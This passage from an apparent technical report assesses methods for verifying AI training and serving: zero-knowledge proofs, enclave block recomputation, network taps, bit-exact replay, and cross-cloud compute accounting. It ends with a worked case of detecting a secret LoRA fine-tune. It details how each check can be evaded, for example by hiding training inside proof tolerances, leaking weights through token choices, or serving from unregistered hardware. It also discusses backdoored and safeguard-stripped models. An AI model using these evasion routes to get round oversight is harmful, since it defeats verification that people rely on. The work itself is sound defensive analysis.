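Shang and Chen's formula doesn't support their claim that the test almost certainly rejects any model whose norm exceeds the bound by more than 10%, with δ below about one in a billion. With 100 sums and this δ, the threshold is about 7.2 times the bound, and a model 10% over the bound has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding the threshold. For a 99% chance of rejection, the norm would have to be about 3.6 times the bound. They also suggest setting the bound at two to three times the norm of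 legitimate updates, so an update might be seven times as large as a legitimate one and still pass.

Testing the average of the squared sums, instead of each sum separately, would probably fix this. About 2,000 sums would then be enough to distinguish a model at the bound from one 10% above it, with error rates of around 0.1%.

The definition of the bound also needs fixing. Shang and Chen define it mainly through the spectral norm, the largest singular value σ₁, but the random-sign test measures the Frobenius norm. For a change spread evenly over all directions of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the Frobenius norm is 64 times σ₁. An honestly declared full fine-tune could therefore stay within the stated limit and still fail the test.

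### Testing rank and sparsity

To test rank, the Operator turns the change into a polynomial. Multiplying the example by 100 gives the rows (2, 1) and (4, 2), which become

2 + Y + 4X + 2XY = (1 + 2X)(2 + Y).

A matrix of rank one splits into a single product like this, and a matrix of rank r splits into a sum of r products. The Operator commits to the factors, and then the Verifier picks random values for X and Y. With X = 3 and Y = 5, both sides equal 49. If the last entry were 3 instead of 2, the left side would be 64 and the claim would fail. The real system picks from around 10^76 possible values, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing.

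Unlike the norm test, this one is exact, so rounding matters. As the earlier example showed, saving a rank-one change in bfloat16 can raise its rank to two, so an Operator that adds an honest LoRA update to the original weights and rounds the result would probably fail the test. If the Operator commits to the unrounded weights instead, the committed model differs slightly from the one it serves.

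To prove that an update is sparse, the Operator commits to a hidden list of the weights it changed. A randomly weighted sum of all the changes must then equal the same sum over only the listed weights. If the list omits any changed weight, the two sums almost never match. The proof grows with the number of changes, so it suits updates to a few hundred weights better than reinforcement learning, which can change hundreds of millions.

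Producing the complete proof for a language model with seven billion weights took 8.2 minutes on one A100. The proof was 3.8 megabytes, and checking it took 0.31 seconds. The proof for ResNet-50, a small image-recognition network, took 12 seconds to produce. Shang and Chen still consider models with 70 billion weights or more an engineering challenge. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a 70-billion-weight model would take about 80 minutes on the same chip.

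### Harmful changes within the limits

Shang and Chen acknowledge that a harmful change can satisfy all three limits. They argue that backdoors and the removal of safeguards usually require larger, denser or higher-rank changes than ordinary fine-tuning. However, they report detection results only for models that exceed a limit, so the results don't show that harmful models usually exceed one.

The experiments described earlier suggest that many don't. Bao and colleagues used LoRA, often with only 100 examples, to teach models to comply with harmful requests, so those changes were low-rank by construction. In the SilentCall experiments, the weights of poisoned models drifted 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of clean ones. SilentCall measured drift by KS distance rather than the norm, but a bound at two to three times the normal drift would allow a gap of this size.

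Small permitted changes can also add up. The system supports a chain of proofs, one for each round of fine-tuning, but ten rounds of rank-8 changes can produce a total change of rank 80. To prevent this, the policy would also have to limit the difference between the latest model and the original.

The proof covers only the two models the Operator commits to. If the Operator fine-tunes another copy without committing to it, the Verifier has nothing to check. The proof also doesn't show which model answers users' questions.

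### Proving the training itself

A proof of the training process can rule out undeclared data inside a declared run, even if the data barely changes the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof for LoRA and similar methods. The proof fails verification if the Operator uses a training example outside the permitted data, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting such as the learning rate.

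These proofs are difficult to produce because they require so much computation. *zkDL* (2023), presented as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training, handled networks with tens of millions of weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes LoRA as the natural starting point for larger models because it changes only a small adapter. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one LoRA training step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving the 78 steps of the nine-minute example would take about 5.4 hours, even if each step used as little data as in the VeriLoRA test.

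*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and weights but usually not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The Verifier needs to know the procedure to check that the Operator followed it.

### Recomputing selected blocks in an enclave

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses enclaves instead. Its system, AFTUNE, is for a client who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model that the client is not allowed to see. The client, here the Verifier, supplies the data and settings. The cloud company, here the Operator, must publish a hash of the base model before the two agree on the job.

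An enclave usually has too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, for example four layers of the model over eight training steps. It works as follows:

1. During training, the Operator stores the values that pass between neighbouring groups of layers. It also stores the weights and optimiser state at intervals, and can reconstruct missing ones later.
2. It sends the Verifier hashes of these boundary states.
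3. After training, the Verifier chooses some blocks at random.
4. For each one, an enclave on the Operator's premises loads the stored states, checks their hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results within a small tolerance.

The blocks form a chain because each group of layers takes the previous group's output as its input, and each block starts with the weights from the end of the previous one. The Operator therefore can't alter a single state without making at least one block inconsistent.

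Recording lengthened training with the simplest optimiser by 11–28% for a language model with 14 billion weights and by 18–36% for one with eight billion, depending on the block size. Using a variant of Adam raised the overhead for the smaller model from 21% to 33%. That run also produced 207 gigabytes of data to store for 2,048 training examples, so 10,000 similar examples would need about one terabyte.

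Jin and colleagues calculated the following detection rates from a sampling formula, for the model with eight billion weights:

| What the Operator did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the training data | 20% | 35.9% |
| Replaced every layer at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Changed 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

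If the Operator secretly fine-tuned all layers between two declared steps, the third row would be the closest match.

For replaced data, the calculated rate rises to 97.8% if the Verifier checks only the first layers, where the data enters. Checking 10% of all blocks would then cover about 85% of the blocks that contain those layers.

The formula assumes that a check always recognises a bad block. To support this assumption, Jin and colleagues used two published methods to edit backdoors into a model's weights, and found large deviations when they recomputed the affected blocks. Checks on the model's answers were less reliable in bfloat16, because normal rounding errors could be as large as the changes caused by deliberate manipulation, so they recommend at least 32-bit precision for these checks.

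Checking takes much longer than training. Each block took about 48 seconds to check in the enclave, so checking a fifth of the roughly 130 blocks would take about 21 minutes. The training run took 76 seconds on GPUs. Several enclaves can share the checking, and it doesn't occupy the GPUs. The Verifier also has to trust the enclave, which is a significant assumption when the Operator owns the machine. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the enclave from their analysis.

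AFTUNE can also check whether an answer came from the committed model. For the two language models, recording the necessary states made answers 4–15% slower, and a later check took 6 to 27 seconds. A zero-knowledge proof can take up to 15 minutes for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights, according to Jin and colleagues. Spot checks could reveal a secretly fine-tuned copy if the Operator used it to serve the client, but not if it served only someone else.

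### A design for frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, Paris) and Nguyen and Wang (Sorbonne University), addresses much larger training runs. The researchers have not built the system, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

The Operator would first commit to the data, the starting weights and a detailed description of the training procedure, which stays private. It would prove one complete training step on examples that the Verifier picks. During the run, it would publish hashes of selected intermediate results, while a device on the network hashes the messages between servers. The Verifier could then challenge randomly chosen steps. The Operator would repeat the calculation and prove that randomly selected entries match both the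 hashes and the declared procedure. If an error affected at least 1% of a result's entries, checking 4,605 random entries would miss it with a probability of about 10^−20 at most.

These proofs could also enforce a limit on total training compute, because each step proof carries a running total that must stay below a declared maximum.

Existing zero-knowledge systems replace the GPU's rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU ran. The new design would check the actual 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, including the rounding. That requires exactly repeatable training, which was 1.6–8.2% slower for a model with seven billion weights on eight H100s. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add an estimate for hashing and expect a total overhead of 2–10% for a model with 405 billion weights.

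Baker and colleagues had cited an estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of ordinary training. The new figure is much lower mainly because the Operator would prove only small samples of the run. Proving one complete step would still take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000.

The largest technical risk is in proving the backward pass. Nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of this step for a complete language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list it as one of 13 open problems and say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

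Even if it works, the design would be poorly suited to finding a small fine-tuning run. If a pretraining run had a million steps of 15 million tokens each, an Operator could fit ten million undeclared tokens into one step, and challenging 1,000 random steps would have only a 0.1% chance of including that step. The design also covers only pretraining of standard "dense" models, and not yet reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token.

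Extra steps would be easier to detect, because the network device would count more exchanges between servers than the Operator declared. But the device doesn't record traffic inside a server. A LoRA run on a single server with eight A100s might take about an hour and need no exchanges with other servers.

### What each method leaves open

| | Shang and Chen | Jin and colleagues | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
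|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Prototype, tested with 7 billion weights | Prototype, tested with 14 billion weights | Design, with only some costs measured |
| What the Verifier must trust | The cryptography, including a one-off setup for the rank test, and the source of random numbers | The enclave and the published hash of the base model | The cryptography and the network device |
| What the Operator must do | Commit to both models and produce the proof | Record the run, store the states and provide enclaves | Make training repeatable, publish hashes, store weights and accept the device |
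| Would a separate fine-tune come to light? | No | Only if the copy answers the client's requests | Perhaps, if its traffic passes the device |

A rule could require such a proof for every model in use, much like the training histories that Baker and colleagues suggest. To enforce it, the Verifier would need to know which models the hardware is running, which a proof about committed weights can't show.

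## Designs that connect the hardware record to the weights

A Verifier may know from telemetry that chips were training on Tuesday night, and from checkpoints that a model changed between Monday and Friday, but still be unable to show that the training caused the change.

### Four combinations of evidence

| Telemetry | Weights | Innocent reading | Guilty reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Unexplained change | A software update set off the alarm, and the Operator handed over the wrong checkpoint | The Operator fine-tuned the model on this hardware |
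| Anomaly | No unexplained change | The chips ran a harmless job missing from the reference recording | The Operator trained a copy and kept it back |
| No anomaly | Unexplained change | The Operator converted the file to another number format | The training took place on other chips, or the detector missed it |
| No anomaly | No unexplained change | Nothing happened | The Operator trained a copy elsewhere, or undetected, and kept it back |

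The second row also covers the run in which Kimpson trained a model but discarded every update. In the last row, an honest Operator and a successful cheat look the same.

Even the first row is weaker evidence than it seems. If the telemetry produces ten false alarms a week and the checkpoints are a week apart, any change in the weights will coincide with some alarm. The Verifier needs evidence that the activity that triggered a particular alarm also changed the weights.

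None of the experiments described so far tests the two records together. Researchers could do this by fine-tuning several models at known times on several chips, removing the labels from both records, and measuring how often a Verifier correctly matches one record to the other.

The proposed designs mostly connect the hardware record to the weights indirectly, through the model's use. A secretly fine-tuned model has little value until someone runs it. The Operator can run it on the monitored cluster, where its answers will differ from the declared model's, or run it elsewhere, which requires moving the new weights off the cluster first.

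### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to put network taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The design works as follows:

1. Customers' requests arrive encrypted. The data centre decrypts them at its entrance, and the device sits just behind that point.
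2. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses for this. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends the Verifier only the hashes.
4. The Operator stores the full data, with a list of the requests and answers behind each hash.
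5. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes. The Operator loads the matching data into a separate, sealed facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the result gives the same hash.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. A passive splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the Operator a copy of everything the device sends to the Verifier. The Operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device is sending nothing else.

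Hashes can still reveal data if they cover too little of it. A language model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so a Verifier could hash every possible one-token message in advance and look up which token matches a given hash. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over many packets.

They estimate the storage cost for 100,000 GPUs that together produce 200 million tokens a second. If the data centre sends each token in its own 200-byte message, a year of traffic fills about 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives to store that would cost around €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is pessimistic about the amount of data, but it covers only the drives, not the sealed facility or the guards. Nobody has built a demonstration device yet, but they expect developing one to cost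 about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The design doesn't cover undeclared hardware, traffic inside the cluster, or the physical security needed to rule out hidden antennas or cables. It is meant to stop the Operator from getting the results of hidden training out, but it doesn't directly prevent the training.

Preventing leaks is harder for fine-tuning than for most workloads because the result can be so small. The main remaining leak is through the model's answers, because a check that tolerates rounding errors leaves the Operator some freedom to choose tokens. The designers put this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token, based on *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). A cluster of 200,000 fully busy GPUs could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under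 three days. At the same rate, a rank-16 LoRA adapter for a 70-billion-weight model, which takes up only about 0.55 gigabytes, would be out in less than two minutes.

### Replaying answers with the declared weights

The leak shrinks if replay becomes more precise, and precise replay also answers a more direct question: did the declared weights produce this answer?

A language model gives each possible next token a score. The serving software then usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the Verifier knows the random-number generator's seed, it can reproduce those random numbers. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the software should pick "no". If the Operator's record contains "yes", the recorded token's total is 0.3 below the highest.

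*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) averages this gap over many tokens. When both sides run the same model, rounding errors occasionally change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied, but over 98% of tokens match exactly. A different model produces more and larger gaps. The Verifier can run the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, as in prefill, which often has three to five times the throughput of generating the answer.

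The researchers tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. With 300 tokens, they detected weights compressed to four bits with an AUROC above 0.999, measured only over false-alarm rates up to 1%. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory in eight bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the largest model, the basic version of the method missed a slight change in sampling temperature when the honest recordings came from several types of GPU.

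They did not test fine-tuned weights. A fine-tune that changes how a model answers most questions should be easier to detect than compression, which is meant to preserve the answers. But a short run with a low learning rate might shift the scores by less than the tolerated rounding errors, and a backdoor that activates only on a trigger would barely change ordinary answers.

Exact replay would solve most of this. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly with ordinary serving software and got identical results to the last bit, as long as these conditions stayed the same:

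- the type of GPU
- the software versions
- the weights and their number format
- the way the software splits the model among chips
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the GPU processes together.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the Operator has to log one extra whole number per forward pass. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so the Verifier may not need the same hardware. The emulator reproduced a full forward pass of a model with four billion weights, though it isn't optimised for speed.

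Exact replay allows no mismatch, so even a small fine-tune is detectable if it changes any value the Verifier compares. If the Operator commits to the model's internal numbers during the original run, the Verifier can compare those as well as the tokens. Comparing tokens alone would miss a fine-tune whenever both models produce the same ones.

### What customers can test without the Operator's help

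A customer has no tap or seed and sees only what the provider's API returns. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined whether customers could tell that a provider had swapped the advertised model for another. They list fine-tuned variants among the possible swaps, but they mostly tested compressed copies.

Tests based on text alone did badly. Classifiers that had to distinguish a compressed model's answers from the original's were right 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, about as often as by guessing. A statistical comparison of many answers worked somewhat better for two models with 70 billion weights. But when the compressed copy wrote only a fifth of the answers, the comparison detected the swap in about 5% of trials, no more often than it would raise a false alarm. Benchmark scores also hardly differed between the original and compressed models.

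Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, gave a stronger signal. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that they can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, using queries that each request only one output token. This is the most direct evidence so far that served outputs can reveal fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also covers full fine-tuning and LoRA, and assumes that the customer receives only the model's answers.

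Both methods are better suited to catching a provider that updates a model without telling anyone than one that is trying to deceive. A deceptive provider can stop publishing log probabilities, which several providers did not offer in March 2025 anyway. It can also recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues point out.

The network tap would close this second loophole. The Verifier picks from answers that real users have already received, so the Operator can't know in advance which requests to answer honestly. If the fine-tuned model wrote 1% of all answers and replaying one of them always exposes it, 300 random replays have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it wrote 0.1%, the Verifier needs about 3,000 replays for the same chance, however large the data centre is.

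### A design for two rival states

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that combines taps and replay. It assumes the hardest case, in which the Operator and the Verifier are hostile states that each have the best hackers in the world. The system should still be installable in existing data centres within weeks or months and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

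The paper separates recording from judging. The taps are as simple as possible and hash the traffic without interpreting it. The Operator adds a manifest listing what the traffic contained and which computations produced it. The records are judged in a sealed room inside the data centre, on at least three separate computers, including one trusted by the Operator, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each computer repeats the sampled work, and a result leaves the room only if their results agree.

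These computers can run the heavy arithmetic on ordinary, untrusted AI chips. They give the chips the inputs but not the answer the Operator claimed, so a corrupted chip can't simply return that answer.

Cankaya argues that totals, such as the share of computing spent on training, give too little evidence of whether an Operator is following the rules, so the system should identify every forward pass. For serving, a tap around each group of a few hundred chips is enough. Training generally needs either a tap around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster cables inside it.

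A small fine-tuning run falls between these two. The 64 chips in the nine-minute example fit easily inside one group, so their gradient exchange never passes the tap. Only the training data has to come in through the tap, and its 10 million tokens are about 40 megabytes of text. The tap hashes this data, but to detect the run, the Verifier would have to select that piece of traffic and recognise it as training data.

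The working paper also proposes resource accounting. The Verifier adds up how much computing the replayed work should have needed and compares the total with what the hardware could do. This is perhaps the closest link between the two records, because it uses declared models to make a prediction about the chips. It has the same weakness as total energy. One thousand A100s provide 24,000 GPU-hours a day, and the example run takes about 9.7. If the accounting is accurate to 1%, about 25 such runs could fit within the error every day, and more if the chips are partly idle at night.

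Cankaya presents the paper as a draft and asks specialists to find mistakes in it. One open question is how much of a data centre's ordinary traffic, such as remote logins and file transfers, an Operator could explain.

### Training on other machines

All of this concerns chips the Verifier knows about. If the Operator fine-tunes a model on sixteen H100s in an unregistered room and brings the new weights to the declared cluster, the telemetry there looks normal because the cluster only serves models. Replay can still reveal the change, since the answers no longer match those the declared weights produce. This case is the third row of the table.

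None of these checks applies if the Operator also serves the model from the unregistered room. A 70-billion-weight model fits on two H100s with a little memory to spare, so sixteen H100s could serve quite a few users. Taps and replay therefore limit how widely an Operator can use an undeclared model more than whether it can make one.

An Operator can also divide the work among cloud companies so no single company sees the whole run. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, that these companies know their customers and share reports on large jobs, and that a developer wants the finished model within about 18 months.

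Their first algorithm compares a job's total operations, operations per second, and traffic between servers with three thresholds. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as potential training. The second algorithm collects all potential training by the same customer. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined jobs are too large or too fast, someone inspects the customer.

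Seferis and Fist argue that splitting a run doesn't reduce the total, and that disguising a job can only add work to it. This is reasonable for frontier training, although they did not test it on real or simulated jobs. They note that the argument could fail for training methods that need very little communication. Experiments on small models have already cut communication about 500-fold.

The thresholds are far too high to catch fine-tuning. The suggested threshold for a single job is 10^24 operations, about 240,000 times the example run. The speed limit is meant to make training a frontier model take at least three to four years. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, that is roughly 10^18 operations per second, while 64 A100s reach at most 2 × 10^16. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their approach fails when someone removes the safeguards from a published model with little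 compute.

Lower thresholds wouldn't help much, because they would flag a large share of ordinary customers. Cloud companies might do better to record hashes of the model files that customers load and save. A regulator could then at least ask why a model declared frozen at one company turned up in a training job at another. But saving the file in a slightly different form changes the hash, so this would mainly catch careless Operators.

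### After an alarm

Kimpson compares alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which need to be explained but don't prove a violation. The comparison also fits the other methods here, since nearly every alarm could have an innocent cause.

Cankaya's working paper names three results of an audit that call for different responses:

- The Operator can't produce the data behind a hash, or the data doesn't match. The Operator has then failed the audit outright.
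- The data matches, but repeating the computation gives a different answer. The cause may be a wrong entry in the log, a technical fault or a different model.
- The computers in the sealed room disagree with each other. No result leaves the room, and the disagreement itself has to be investigated.

The paper doesn't specify what an investigation consists of, but it explains why both sides should agree on this beforehand. The checks won't deter cheating if an Operator can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya wants a fixed series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The system should also go through a test period so that both sides learn what its typical faults look like.

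Two further rules seem sensible. The Operator should have to preserve its logs and stored traffic as soon as an alarm goes off, because the evidence of a nine-minute run is easy to delete. It also shouldn't see what the sensors recorded until it has explained what the chips were doing, because otherwise it can make up an explanation that fits.

### From alarm to finding: a model declared frozen

Suppose an Operator has declared that 64 A100s only serve one frozen 70-billion-weight model, but one night uses them to train a LoRA adapter on the 10 million tokens from the earlier example. LoRA cuts the run from nine minutes to about six, with 78 optimiser steps 4.7 seconds apart.

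We assume the Verifier has a current probe on every chip, a tap around the cluster and a hash of the declared weights. This is generous, because nobody has tested such probes on a model that runs on many chips.

All 64 monitors raise an alarm within seconds and keep it on for six minutes. At the rate in Kimpson's experiment, one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 64 chips would produce about seven scattered false alarms an hour, so the Verifier normally ignores isolated alarms. Sixty-four alarms at once must have a common cause, but that cause could be harmless, such as a software update.

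The Operator preserves its records and says that engineers were testing the system with very long prompts. That is plausible, because reading prompts resembles training. Inspectors watch the engineers repeat the test. It sets off the alarm again, but the current doesn't dip every 4.7 seconds as it did in the original recording, so the test explains only the alarm.

The hash of the declared model file is correct, but this doesn't clear the Operator, because a LoRA adapter is stored in a separate file. Snapshots of the chips' memory might show the adapter, if the chips could take them.

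The Verifier selects 300 answers at random from the traffic since the alarm. Computers in the sealed room replay them on the declared model and reproduce 296 exactly. They retry the remaining four with other plausible batch sizes and software versions, but the answers still don't match. A wrong software version would probably have affected far more than four answers, so a second model is now the most likely explanation.

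Faced with this evidence, the Operator hands over an adapter, its training data and the code. With the adapter added, the model reproduces all four answers. Repeating the training on the declared data gives the same adapter, within the tolerance for rounding errors. The repeat takes about six minutes on the same type of chip, and the current dips every 4.7 seconds.

The Verifier can report that the Operator fine-tuned a model it had declared frozen and served the result to users. The evidence for this is strong because it rests on matching answers and a repeated run. The evidence that the training took place on these chips that night is weaker, since any run with equally long steps would produce the same rhythm in the hardware record. The first finding is enough to show that the Operator broke a promise to keep the model frozen.

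If the Operator refuses to hand over anything, the four answers still show that it served a model other than the declared one. But the Verifier can't tell what that model learned, or whether it was produced during the six minutes in question.

But if the Operator never uses the adapter on this cluster, all 300 answers match, and so would 3,000. The Verifier can search the servers' disks and ask about every large file that left through the tap, but a 0.55-gigabyte adapter is easy to overlook or delete. Unless the Verifier finds it, they can report only six minutes of undeclared work on 64 chips.
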